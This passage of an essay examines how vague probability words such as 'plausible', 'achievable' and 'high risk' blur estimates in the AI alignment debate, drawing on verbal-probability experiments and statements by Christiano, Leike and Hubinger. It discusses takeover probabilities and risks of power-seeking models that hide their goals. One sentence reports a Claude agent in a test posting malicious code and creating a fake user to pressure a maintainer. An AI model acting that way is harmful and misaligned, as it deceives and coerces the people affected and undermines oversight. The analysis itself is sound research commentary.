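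The order of the questions leaves some doubt, because participants gave their numbers before explaining the doctor's motive. Some may have given a high number for deafness out of worry and then attributed it to the doctor's tact. The experiment also tested only one word.

Speakers may use "possibly" out of tact less often than hearers assume. In eight experiments with 4,143 people for a doctoral thesis on health communication, Clelland found that people with uncertain, threatening news tended to be subtly indirect rather than use explicit terms such as "possibly". A patient who raises their estimate of the risk to allow for the doctor's tact may be correcting for tact the doctor didn't use.

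Speakers can also hedge to protect themselves. A doctor who mentions that a disease is "possible" avoids the embarrassment of having missed it. *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* describes experiments in which hearers changed the number they attached to a phrase when they assumed that the speaker was polite or cautious. It also notes that almost all earlier research studied hearers, so much less is known about how often speakers hedge in these ways.

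Speakers and hearers can attach different numbers to a phrase even when nobody has feelings to protect. In two experiments described by Wallsten and Budescu, hearers generally interpreted forecasts as probabilities closer to 50% than the forecasters had intended. Rakotondravony and colleagues found the opposite in their coloured-tile experiment, so the direction of the gap is unsettled.

In the alignment debate, the tact explanation predicts a smaller severity effect than the worry or prudence explanations do. A researcher who warns the public about AI isn't giving one listener bad news about their own body, so readers have less reason to suspect tact, but more reason to wonder about self-interest. When an employee of an AI company calls a catastrophe "possible", some readers will suspect that the employee is worried but protecting the company, and should take the word to mean a higher probability.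 Others will suspect the company of exaggerating the danger to make its products look powerful, and should take it to mean a lower one.

### Directionality

"A chance" draws attention to the possibility that an event will happen, while "not certain" draws attention to the possibility that it won't, whatever number either phrase suggests. Researchers call this property directionality. Unlike the other effects in this section, it can change what people do without changing the number they give.

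In 1999 Teigen and Wibecke Brun asked people whether they would advise Marianne, a migraine patient, to try a new and controversial treatment. Nearly everyone who read that there was "some possibility" of it helping said yes, compared with only a third of those who read that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help. The first wording led to almost three times as many recommendations, as Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities*, although a control group had assigned both phrases the same numbers, about 30–35%. Another group was given a number instead of a phrase, and 58% of them recommended the treatment.

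Directionality also affects who gets credit for a forecast. In an experiment that Teigen first presented in 1987, one forecaster said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 and another said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of participants thought the second forecaster had a higher probability in mind. Yet when a separate group learned that the price had reached $20, two-thirds of them judged the first forecaster to have been more right.

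A simple test for directionality is to ask people to finish a sentence. They complete "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because..." with reasons for a rise, such as greater demand, but complete "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because..." with reasons against one, such as new oil fields. The choice of phrase affects which evidence readers think about, which may be why the advice to Marianne changed so much.

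Speakers choose between negative phrases such as "unlikely" and positive ones such as "a chance" partly by comparing the probability with what someone else has said. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, cite an earlier finding that people more often called a 30% probability "unlikely" after hearing an estimate of 50%, and "a chance" after hearing an estimate of 10%. "Unlikely" can therefore sound like a reply to someone who thinks the event is more probable.

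Their own experiments, with 4,150 people in total, showed that readers do hear it that way. In one, participants put "unlikely" at 24% on average and "a small possibility" at 19%. Yet 48% thought that a climate scientist who called a 3°C temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with the other scientists in a discussion, compared with 22% when the scientist spoke of "a small possibility".

Another experiment attributed the forecasts to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Participants guessed that 42 out of 100 scientists would agree that warming was "unlikely" to reach 3°C, 59 would agree that there was "a small probability" of it, and 62 would agree that there was "a 10–33% probability". The wording did not clearly affect how concerned participants were, though participants in a later experiment were more concerned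 when they read "a small probability".

Dalrymple, who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 5–8%, could truthfully write that it is "unlikely" or that there is "a small chance" of it. Judging by these experiments, "a small chance" would win more support for precautions, and "unlikely" would make experts look more divided. Wording should have similar effects in statements about success. A researcher who says it is "not quite certain" that alignment will work may sound more confident than one who calls success "possible", but will get less credit if it does work.

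### Prior belief

Climate science is a useful comparison for the alignment debate because readers often come to it with strong views. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked people to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and put numbers on the probability words. Their answers differed considerably from the meanings the IPCC had assigned to those words. Wintle and colleagues report that in follow-up studies, people's interpretations varied with their ideology, their beliefs about climate change and their experience of it.

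In one of the follow-ups, the average reading was 54% for "likely" and 44% for "unlikely", so the two words were only 10 points apart. In Kucharski's quiz, where the words had no subject, they were 54 points apart. The subject can't explain all of this very large difference, because the samples and questions also differed and the IPCC's official definitions may have confused some readers.

Wintle and colleagues found no such link with politics in how people interpreted intelligence reports. They gave 924 people, more than half of them Australian, eight statements from American reports, including one that said the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Participants gave a minimum, a maximum and a best estimate of the probability that the authors meant to convey, and placed themselves on a scale from very liberal to very conservative. Political position had no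 detectable relationship with their best estimates and only a negligible one with the width of their ranges.

This is consistent with the climate results, because Wintle and colleagues didn't ask what participants thought about Afghanistan or foreign policy. Political ideology is a fair guide to someone's views on climate change, but probably a poor one to whether an Australian expects the Afghan government to lose ground. Readers' interpretations may depend on their beliefs about the subject itself, and on their politics only when the two are correlated.

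The climate results may reflect motivated reasoning, in which people interpret a word to suit the view they already hold. But the averaging that Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox found could produce the same pattern without that motive. Someone who thinks a climate disaster is improbable starts from a low figure, just as the forecasters did with deadly reactions to a vaccine. Some participants may also have given their own estimate of the probability instead of the one they thought the authors meant. A correlation between beliefs and numbers fits all three explanations.

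Prior beliefs can also change how much the choice of phrase matters. In the last experiment by Juanchich and colleagues, with 873 people in the United Kingdom, switching from "unlikely" to "a small probability" raised the perceived agreement among scientists less, and sometimes not at all, when the forecast went beyond what participants expected. Careful wording may therefore have the least effect on readers who find a forecast far-fetched, as many people do with human extinction from AI.

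Averaging also predicts that readers will interpret statements about alignment as closer to their own view. Suppose two people would both normally read "could happen" as 40%, the median in Kucharski's quiz, but one puts the probability that AI kills all humans at 2% and the other at 60%. If they weight the word and their own belief equally, the first will read Hubinger's warning that AI "could kill all humans" as 21% and the second as 50%. A survey could easily test this, but it would have to ask participants what they think about AI, since asking whether they lean left or right might show no effect.

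## What "possible", "plausible" and "achievable" assert

The surveys described so far asked people to turn a word into a number, which assumes that the speaker had a number in mind. This assumption is usually fair for "likely" or "unlikely", but someone who calls an outcome "possible", "plausible" or "achievable" may not have considered its probability.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the science of AI risk, advised by experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its executive summary calls it "plausible" that AI progress between now and 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. Over the whole period, these three outcomes exclude one another, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. "Plausible" therefore can't mean "more likely than not" here, because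 three probabilities above 50% would add up to more than 150%.

The same reasoning shows how low a probability "plausible" must cover. If n mutually exclusive outcomes are all plausible, at least one of them has a probability of 1/n or less. With three outcomes, that is 33%. Bengio and colleagues took their detailed scenarios from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD. It separates a plateau from a slowdown, which makes four outcomes and lowers the figure to 25%. The paper also describes eight variants, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Superintelligence", and treats them all as plausible. If each of the twelve scenarios is an exact profile of what AI can do in 2030, they exclude one another, and "plausible" has to cover a probability of 1/12 (about 8%) or less.

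Hobbs and colleagues deliberately assigned no probabilities to their scenarios. They called a scenario "plausible" if the evidence was too weak to discount it. The experts they consulted mostly expected AI in 2030 to resemble one of the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues, but all thought a wider range was plausible.

Bengio and colleagues report probabilities for one kind of acceleration. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that two years in the near future would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among specialists in forecasting AI and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists skilled at forecasting. The probability of dramatic acceleration of any kind would be somewhat higher. Even so, a reader who takes "plausible" to mean 50–60%, a reasonable guess for the word on its own, would probably greatly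 overestimate it.

### Shah's account

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, has proposed an explanation of what speakers are reporting when they use such words. In his simple model, a person thinking about the future has a few firm constraints that rule some futures out. One of his examples is that a widely deployed artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will have a massive impact. The person also has a collection of scenarios they can imagine, each of which would surprise them about equally little. The words describe where a claim stands in relation to the two:

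- "Plausible": the claim is among the scenarios the speaker imagines.
- "Possible": the speaker hadn't imagined it, but it breaks none of the firm constraints.
- "Definitely": a firm constraint would break if the claim were false.
- "Implausible": the claim breaks a firm constraint.

Shah admits that speakers also use "possible" for a claim that breaks a constraint they accept may be wrong. These two uses should correspond to quite different probabilities.

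Sorting a claim into one of these categories is quick because it is close to how Shah says he reasons. To give a probability, the speaker also has to estimate how many scenarios they are imagining, allow for the chance that their whole picture is wrong, and consider what other informed people believe.

Suppose a researcher can imagine eight futures for AI, all equally unsurprising, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the actual future is one she hasn't imagined. The eight share the remaining 80%, so each gets 10%. If she had drawn finer distinctions and imagined forty futures, each would get 2%. She might raise her figure for one of them if colleagues she trusts put it at 30%, but she would have called that future "plausible" at each of these probabilities.

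How finely people divide the outcomes can affect whether they call one plausible, even when its probability stays the same. If a bag holds 100 numbered balls, it seems natural to call it plausible that number 23 will be drawn, since no other ball has a better chance. If the bag holds 99 white balls and one black one, many people would hesitate to call drawing the black ball plausible, though its chance is also 1%.

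Shah based this account on his own thinking, and nobody seems to have tested it on other people. It does fit some of the language of the debate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superhuman AI to end in disaster, writes in *The Problem* that it is "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and that it would be "moderately surprised" if such AI were still two decades away. Both phrases describe a reaction to a scenario without giving the scenario's probability.

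The account might also explain why survey answers for "possible" cluster near zero and near 50%. If the word doesn't imply a particular probability, people asked to give one may choose a very low figure because the speaker has only declined to rule the event out, or 50% because they have been told nothing about the odds. But not all English speakers use these words as Shah does. Some use "plausible" to concede as little as they can to an idea, and treat it as weaker than "possible".

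### A detailed scenario

Shah observes that adding detail to a scenario often doesn't make it more surprising. Each added detail does make the scenario less probable, though, because it is one more thing that has to come true.

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios. Each makes assumptions about six uncertainties: AI's capabilities, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it displaces and how far countries cooperate. In one, "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, misaligned systems pose severe risks, many workers lose their jobs, and competitors neglect safety as they race each other.

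Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 25% chance that AI outperforms experts by 2030. If it does, there is a 50% chance that misaligned systems pose severe risks, so the probability of both is 12.5%. If both happen, there is an 80% chance of widespread job losses, so the probability of all three is 10%. If all three happen, there is a 70% chance that competitors neglect safety, so the probability of the full story is 7%. The full story may still be more convincing than the bare claim that AI will outperform experts, because its parts explain one another. For instance, a race explains why anyone would release a misaligned system. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging a combination of events more probable than one of the events alone.

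Even the most probable combination can be improbable. If the six uncertainties were independent and each had two outcomes, one with a 60% chance, the most probable of the 64 combinations would have a probability of 0.6⁶, or just under 5%. Real uncertainties about AI are related, which could make some combinations much more probable than that.

The Government Office for Science built its first set of "plausible" scenarios in 2023 from five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed those whose parts didn't fit together, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, not the five most probable, so "plausible" didn't mean likely. The Office puts estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its work and expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios. It therefore doesn't commit the fallacy itself,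 but a reader who treats "plausible" as a probability easily could.

The OECD paper raises the same problem in a simpler form. AI that far exceeds human abilities by 2030 must have reached human level on the way, so "Superintelligence" can't be more probable than AI reaching at least human level by then. Hobbs and colleagues call both plausible, and a reader can't tell from the word that one is less probable than the other.

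People who find a detailed story more plausible may be using the word to mean something other than probability, as Shah thinks, or they may be misjudging probability, so these examples don't prove him right. Either way, adding detail can make a claim sound more plausible while making it less probable.

### Possible relative to what?

The standard account of "possible" in linguistics and philosophy comes from the semanticist Angelika Kratzer. *On Kratzer's "The Notional Category of Modality"* (2022) calls her analysis "the classic approach", and an encyclopedia entry, *Modality and Language* (von Fintel, 2006), explains how it works.

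In Kratzer's account, background conditions select a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. "Sandy might be home" is true if Sandy is home in at least one world in the set, and "Sandy must be home" is true if Sandy is home in all of them. One world out of a million is enough for "might". A probability would require a weight for every world, which "might" doesn't provide.

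The same sentence can therefore be true or false depending on the background the speaker has in mind. That background may be what is known, what the circumstances allow, what the law permits or what would serve some goal. Speakers can name it, as in "considering the evidence before us", but they usually leave listeners to work it out.

Some sentences require a ranking of possible worlds as well as a selection of them. Suppose a city bans double parking and Robin has double parked, so Robin must pay a fine. In worlds where everybody obeys the law, nobody double parks, so nobody has a fine to pay. Kratzer's solution is to select the worlds that fit the facts, including Robin's double parking, and then rank them by the law, with the worlds where Robin pays at the top. When the worlds are selected by somebody's evidence, the ranking can instead put the most normal ones first. So a person who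 says that a worldwide pause in AI development "isn't possible" may be leaving out far-fetched worlds rather than claiming that no conceivable chain of events leads to a pause.

When "possible" concerns evidence, it also matters whose evidence it is. In *The Nature of Epistemic Space* (2001), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a scenario epistemically possible for someone if nothing that person knows excludes it. This is close to Shah's "possible", except that Shah's firm constraints are beliefs, which might be false. Suppose an outside researcher says it is possible that a company's newest model hides its goals, and an employee who has seen the internal tests replies that it isn't. The researcher's statement may be correct given what the researcher knows, yet the employee seems to contradict it. Philosophers still disagree about how to explain such exchanges.

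Whether an outcome seems plausible also depends on when the evidence was gathered. Hobbs and colleagues used information available up to October 2025 and considered it plausible that AI would plateau at about the level it had then reached. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best AI systems of 2025 had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person about two and a half hours. By February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out, the figure was 12 hours, according to measurements by the research organisation METR that the Government Office for Science reports. AI progress might still stall, but at a higher level than the paper described.

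A speaker can also change what they mean by "possible" in the middle of an argument. *Beware arguments from possibility* warns about people who call something possible, draw far-reaching conclusions from that, and then say, when challenged, that they only meant it sounded plausible to them. "Alignment is possible in principle" could mean that alignment contradicts nothing we know, which is a strong claim, or only that the speaker hasn't noticed a contradiction, which is a very weak one.

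Shah's account resembles an older rival to Kratzer's that von Fintel traces to Immanuel Kant. On that view, words like "possible" comment on a claim without changing what it asserts. The logician Gottlob Frege thought that calling something necessary gives "a hint about the grounds for my judgment". This view is hard to apply when the word is part of a larger claim. Someone who says "if alignment is possible, we should pay for more research" isn't commenting on their reasoning, since they haven't said that alignment is possible. In such sentences the word must describe something that could be true or false, and the background conditions determine what that is.

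### Readings of "achievable"

"Achievable" has more unstated conditions than "possible", because achieving something requires people, methods and time. In the alignment debate, at least five of them vary from speaker to speaker.

The weakest claim is that alignment is achievable in principle, meaning that a method exists that would work, even if nobody ever finds it. A stronger claim is that current methods will work, perhaps with refinements.

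Whether alignment is achievable also depends on a third condition, the date by which it must be done. According to *The Problem*, MIRI's research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. They are denying that people can achieve alignment in time, but they could still believe that people could do it in a century. In 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to find out how to align superintelligent systems.

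The fourth is effort. The 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* called alignment a solvable problem "if we get our act together" and complained that few people were working on it. Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, has written that political will for international coordination, together with heavy investment in safety, could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. According to Transformer, he considers the risk "very elastic" to how hard people try. Transformer also quotes Jan Leike as saying, "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved."

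Lastly, speakers may have different AI systems in mind. Evan Hubinger considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", but published that view under the title *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. The two statements are compatible because the hard problem he means is aligning later systems. Leike made a similar distinction in 2023, while helping to lead OpenAI's four-year project. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that the team's approach was "pretty likely going to work". In the same interview he conceded that people alive today might be unable to solve the full problem of aligning superintelligence. He thought they didn't have to, because aligning the next generation of models was substantially easier.

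One person can consistently assign a different probability to each reading. The figures below are for an imaginary researcher, Dana. "Advanced systems" means systems far more capable than people.

| What "alignment is achievable" might mean | Dana's credence |
|---|---|
| Some method would align advanced systems, whether or not anyone finds it | 95% |
| Present methods can align today's models | 85% |
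| With the effort now being made, researchers will have a method for advanced systems by the end of 2050 | 65% |
| With an emergency effort, they will have one by the end of 2030 | 50% |
| With the effort now being made, they will have one by the end of 2030 | 25% |
| Present methods will already work for advanced systems | 15% |

These numbers are consistent with each other. If present methods already work for advanced systems, researchers will have a working method in 2030, so the 15% can't be higher than the 25%. A method that exists in 2030 will still exist in 2050, so the 65% can't be lower than the 25%. More effort shouldn't make success less likely, so the 50% shouldn't be lower than the 25% either. Nobody can find a method unless one exists, so no figure for advanced systems can exceed 95%.

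If a journalist asks Dana whether alignment is achievable, she could honestly answer "almost certainly" or "probably not". She could also answer "yes, if we try", because she thinks an emergency effort would raise the chance of success by 2030 from 25% to 50%. Someone who hears only "achievable" can't tell whether she is reassuring them or asking for help.

Even a precise reading leaves out whether anyone will use the method. If Dana thinks there is a 25% chance that developers will have a method by 2030, and an 80% chance that they would adopt it if they had it, her credence that they will both have and adopt it is 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%.

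### Christiano's versions of "doom"

Statements of pessimism have the same problem, because "doom" can refer to several different events. After people misinterpreted some numbers Paul Christiano gave on a podcast, he published separate probabilities in the spring of 2023 for the events they might have had in mind. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces the list.

Christiano estimated a 22% chance of AI takeover. This combines a 15% chance that people build AI systems that take over with a 7% chance that the systems people build don't take over but build smarter ones, and a takeover happens later.

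He estimated the risk of mass death separately, giving a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of the creation of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Of those 20 percentage points, 11 were for deaths caused by a takeover and 9 for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war. So he thought most people would survive in roughly half of the takeovers.

He gave a 46% probability to the broadest event, that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years. This is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia.

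In 2023, Christiano's probability of "doom" was 11% if "doom" meant that an AI takeover kills most people and 46% if it meant that humanity ruins its future. A number can therefore be as ambiguous as a word when the event is unclear, and asking "how likely?" wouldn't have clarified which event "doom" referred to. His warnings had become more urgent by November 2026.

Christiano's estimate also depended on how much effort he assumed people would make to avoid a takeover. In the discussion that followed, he said his 15% would be more like 50% if nobody made any effort. If that continued indefinitely and nothing else went wrong first, he would raise it to perhaps 80–90%. He added that the answer depended heavily on what "no effort" meant.

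Press coverage was less precise. On 3 May, Bove (2023) reported in Fortune that Christiano saw "a non-zero chance" that advanced AI could take control of humanity "and even annihilate it". "Non-zero" is consistent with his estimates of a 22% chance of takeover and an 11% chance of a takeover that kills most people, but it would also be consistent with a chance of one in a billion.

### The case for not giving a number

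Organisations that write scenarios have a reason to avoid probabilities. The Government Office for Science argues that the future of AI involves "deep uncertainty", in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that calculating probabilities can't resolve it. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted had little confidence in their own predictions and worried about developments that nobody had thought of. If so, scenario writers can honestly use "plausible" to tell policymakers that a scenario deserves their attention, without claiming to know more than that. Sherman Kent likewise wanted intelligence analysts to use "possible" for developments they couldn't assign odds to.

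Such a word is useful to planners even without probabilities. They can check whether a policy for retraining workers would work in each of the five scenarios and revise it where it fails.

But experts often know more than "plausible" conveys. Those in the OECD study leaned towards the two middle scenarios, but the sentence in Bengio and colleagues' executive summary leaves this out. *International AI safety report 2026*, a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, leaves out both the leaning and the word "plausible", and lists what AI "could" do. A reader of either might reasonably assume the outcomes are equally likely, which isn't what the experts believed.

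The Office's argument is also weaker than it seems. New evidence can narrow deep uncertainty, and the Office rewrote its 2023 scenarios partly because AI had advanced so quickly. It also judges likelihood elsewhere in the same document, where it expects that AI systems in 2030 "will likely operate even more autonomously" than they do now.

A numerical estimate doesn't have to be precise. Christiano called his credences best guesses and asked readers to treat them as having half a significant figure. He said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. That range is wide, but it excludes a probability of 2%, which the word "possible" would allow.

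Shah uses words to describe the state of his reasoning, but he thinks probabilities are the right tool for decisions, because people need them to compare the expected results of different actions. But for a small precaution, such as spending a few weeks on an emergency plan for "Take-Off", a government may only need to know that experts take the scenario seriously.

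## How the words hide disagreement about alignment and create it

People who argue about alignment compare their own belief with what they think the other person believes. In a simple model, the true gap is the difference between two people's credences, and the perceived gap is the difference between one person's credence and the number that person takes the other's word to mean. Words hide disagreement when the perceived gap is smaller than the true gap, and inflate it when the perceived gap is larger.

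Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 10% chance that people lose control of advanced AI, Owen thinks there is a 60% chance, and both call it "plausible". If each assumes the other uses the word the same way, Nadia will think Owen means about 10% and Owen will think Nadia means about 60%, so neither will notice that their estimates differ by 50 percentage points. Some members of Kent's Board probably misunderstood each other in this way when they approved the phrase "serious possibility".

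Nadia and Owen can also perceive different gaps. If Nadia believes that most people use "plausible" to mean about 55%, she perceives a gap of 45 points while Owen still perceives none. He then can't see why she thinks they disagree.

Suppose two people both put the chance at 30%, but one calls it "a real chance" and the other calls it "unlikely". In Kucharski's quiz, the median reading of "unlikely" was 20%. The quiz didn't include "a real chance", but the similar phrase "realistic possibility" had a median of 60%. On those readings, the person who said "a real chance" thinks the other's estimate is 10 points lower than their own, and the person who said "unlikely" thinks the other's is 30 points higher. A bystander who hears both remarks thinks the estimates are 40 points apart, although they are identical.

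The model leaves out directionality, which is whether a phrase draws attention to the chance that something will happen or the chance that it won't. A listener who correctly takes "unlikely" to mean 30% may still hear it as a rebuttal, so two people can start arguing even when their estimates match and neither has misread the other's number.

### Which disagreements grow

Misreading the probability another person has in mind always makes the disagreement look larger if the error moves that probability away from the reader's own. An error towards the reader's own probability makes the disagreement look smaller, unless the error is more than twice the true gap. The other person then seems even further away, on the opposite side. Misreading can therefore easily shrink a large disagreement, but it can only make people who agree exactly seem further apart than they are.

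The spread of survey answers gives a rough estimate of the size of these effects. The numbers that two random readers assign to "could happen" differ by about 21 points on average, or 1.13 times the standard deviation, so two people who hold the same credence would typically perceive a gap of that size. (The factor is 2/√π, the product of √2, because both people's numbers vary, and √(2/π), the average size of a bell-curve deviation relative to its standard deviation.) The table extends the calculation to people whose credences differ.

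| True gap (points) | Average perceived gap (points) | Chance that "could happen" hides part of the true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 0% |
| 10 | 22 | 28% |
| 30 | 33 | 49% |
| 50 | 51 | 50% |

On average, a 10-point disagreement looks more than twice as large as it is. A 50-point disagreement looks about the right size on average, but only because the phrase makes it look smaller in half the cases and larger in the other half.

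These figures are based on the assumption that speakers use a phrase for the same number they would type into a quiz, and they don't account for probabilities stopping at 0 and 100. They are also based on the assumption that readers' own views don't influence how they interpret the phrase, though experiments on weather forecasters and students suggest they do. If readers averaged a word's usual meaning with their own estimate, every perceived gap would halve. The phrase would then hide part of a 50-point disagreement 97% of the time instead of 50%, and people who agree would perceive a gap of about 10 points instead of 21.

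Whether vague words mostly create disagreement about alignment or mostly hide it depends on how strongly readers' own views influence their interpretations. No published study appears to have measured what probabilities readers take from real texts about alignment, let alone compared them with what the writers meant. The best available substitute is to take some prominent statements and look for numerical probabilities given by the same people.

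### Christiano's "high risk"

In November 2026, Christiano warned of "a high risk" of AI takeover within three years. The only three-year figure he gave was a coin flip, assuming development at full speed. He had published an estimate without that condition two months earlier. According to Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away*, Christiano thought there was a 4% chance that people would catastrophically lose control of AI in the following year, and a 15% chance in the following three years. He acknowledged that these were subjective judgements. If he still believed this in November, "high risk" could mean as little as 15%.

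*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term". In November he again called the risk over the next six to twelve months "meaningful", but the number beside the word had apparently gone from 4% to about 10%, a change that readers could not have seen from the adjective alone.

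Christiano's estimate may hardly have changed since September, when it was 4%. He told Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". 4% is closer to 1% by subtraction but closer to 10% by ratio, because it is four times 1% while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. People who think about small risks often compare them by ratio, so Christiano could have said the same thing in September. Constantin put "about 10%" in the headline, which is the natural reading but not the only one.

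Some of Christiano's other phrases can be matched to numbers. He told Patel there was "a reasonable chance" that within a year developers would produce AI systems much better than humans at almost everything. Shortly afterwards he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe a 1/3" if development didn't slow. In Toronto he said that even if governments acted, the risk would remain "exceptionally high", according to Wells. He hoped government action would bring the risk below 50%, so "exceptionally high" must include some probabilities in that range.

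Few readers would guess from the word "high" that Christiano puts the risk at 15%. The small group whose readings Duan and colleagues tabulated took "high chance" to mean 81%. Christiano presumably calls the risk high because it is far above what anyone should accept. A reader who takes "high" as a description of the odds will overestimate his credence, perhaps by more than 50 points.

Journalists paraphrased the lecture differently. Wells's subheading was "AI will probably kill most of us". Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, wrote that AI "may try to take over in the next three years". "Probably" suggests a chance above 50%. Kucharski's participants took "may" to mean about 40%, and Gibbs's sentence applies it only to an attempt to take over. Readers of the two articles could easily argue about how worried Christiano is, though both articles describe the same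 lecture.

Wells's subheading may come from a different remark. Christiano said that for most people in the room, the most likely reason they would die was "an AI accident". The most likely cause only has to be more likely than each of the others, but the remark sounds like a claim that they will probably die this way. An AI accident could be someone's most likely cause of death at 21% if their chance of dying from heart disease were 20%, from cancer 18%, and from any other cause less than that.

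Dellinger's article also compares two other researchers. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that he was "very worried" that people might lose control of their future in the next three to twelve months. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, saw "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that within a year misalignment would stop people from living normally, for instance because they were dead or a major war had started. Dellinger wrote that Shlegeris "went further". Shlegeris did describe worse outcomes, but Lifland's sentence contains no probability, so he might put the chance of losing control at 5% or at 40%.

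Without the figure in brackets, Shlegeris's phrase "realistic possibility" would have misled many readers too. The median participant in Kucharski's quiz read it as 60%, three times Shlegeris's figure.

### "Solvable" and "hard"

Jan Leike's statement that alignment "increasingly looks solvable" is harder to turn into a number, because "increasingly" fits a rise from 20% to 40% as well as one from 85% to 95%. Leike also writes in *Alignment is not solved* that he is more optimistic about alignment than ever before, which again only compares his current credence with his past credence.

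Leike seems to have given only one figure publicly. In 2023 Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked him for his p(doom), and Leike replied that his answer would depend more on his mood than on "any actual property of the world". Wiblin then offered his own guess, more than 10% and less than 90%, and Leike said he would probably give that range too. The estimate excludes only the most extreme views, is more than three years old, and covers every way AI could turn out very badly, including some that have nothing to do with alignment.

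Leike's evidence shows more clearly what he is optimistic about. Anthropic measures alignment by having one AI model try to provoke another into misbehaving, while a third judges the result. By this measure, its models improved greatly over six months of 2025. After fairly simple additions to their training, the rate of one serious kind of misbehaviour fell to "essentially 0". Leike concludes that developers can manage such problems in present models as they scale up training. But he also writes that aligning superintelligence "might end up being extremely difficult".

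Leike wrote in January 2026 that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". Later that year, a Claude agent in a UK AI Security Institute test posted malicious code and created a fake user to pressure the software's maintainer, according to Field's report of what Christiano said in Toronto. Readers can't tell from Leike's phrase how much an event like this should have changed his mind, because it doesn't indicate how likely he thought a solution was to begin with.

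Evan Hubinger's title, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, doesn't give odds of success either. Hubinger grades the difficulty of alignment on a scale by Chris Olah, a colleague at Anthropic, whose levels include the steam engine, the Apollo programme, and P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. Hubinger thinks it "very possible" that alignment is as difficult as Apollo, but Apollo landed people on the Moon eight years after Kennedy set the goal. "Hard" describes how much work a problem needs, and a hard problem can have good odds of being solved if enough people work on it.

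Unlike Leike, Hubinger gives numbers for parts of his view. In early 2024 he estimated the chance that each of three problems in training would prove catastrophic:

- Training a model to predict huge amounts of text could by itself produce a misaligned agent: 5–10%, which he lowered to 1–5% in 2025.
- Further training could accidentally favour a misaligned "persona", one of the characters a model can play: 10–15%.
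- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, could favour agents that seek power and hide their goals: 20–25%.

He gave no new figures for the last two, though he still considered the long tasks the most worrying. If his old figures still hold, the chance that at least one of the three proves catastrophic depends on how they overlap. If the less probable problems occur only alongside the most probable one, that chance is 20–25%. If no two occur together, the figures add up to 31–45%. If the problems are independent, the chance is between about 29% (1 − 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.80) and about 39% (1 − 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.75).

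Hubinger's figures imply a 55–80% chance that none of these problems proves catastrophic. This isn't quite his probability that alignment succeeds, because the list omits the problem of overseeing systems smarter than people. But it shows that someone can call alignment "hard" and "unsolved" while thinking that several of its main dangers probably won't materialise.

Suppose a reader takes "increasingly looks solvable" to mean a 90% chance of success and "hard, unsolved" to mean 40%. To that reader, Leike and Hubinger are 50 points apart. But everything quoted here would also fit if both put the chance at about 75%, or if their estimates differed by 30 points.

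### Do Leike and Hubinger contradict each other?

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers described a way to check whether people are only arguing about words. He calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. One of his examples comes from the psychologist William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, beside it and behind it, since the squirrel faces him the whole time. Once people separate these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

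Chalmers tests whether a dispute is verbal by banning the suspect expression. The parties then look for a part of their original dispute that they can state without the expression and still disagree about. If they find one, at least some of the dispute is real. If they can't, the dispute is verbal, though Chalmers makes an exception for concepts so basic that nobody can express them in other terms.

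For Leike and Hubinger, the words to ban are "solvable", "solved" and "hard". Their posts then agree on a good deal:

- Present models mostly behave as their makers intend.
- Nobody has a reliable way to check the work of systems far more capable than people.
- Developers should build an AI that can do alignment research about as well as people can, and have it work on aligning more capable systems.

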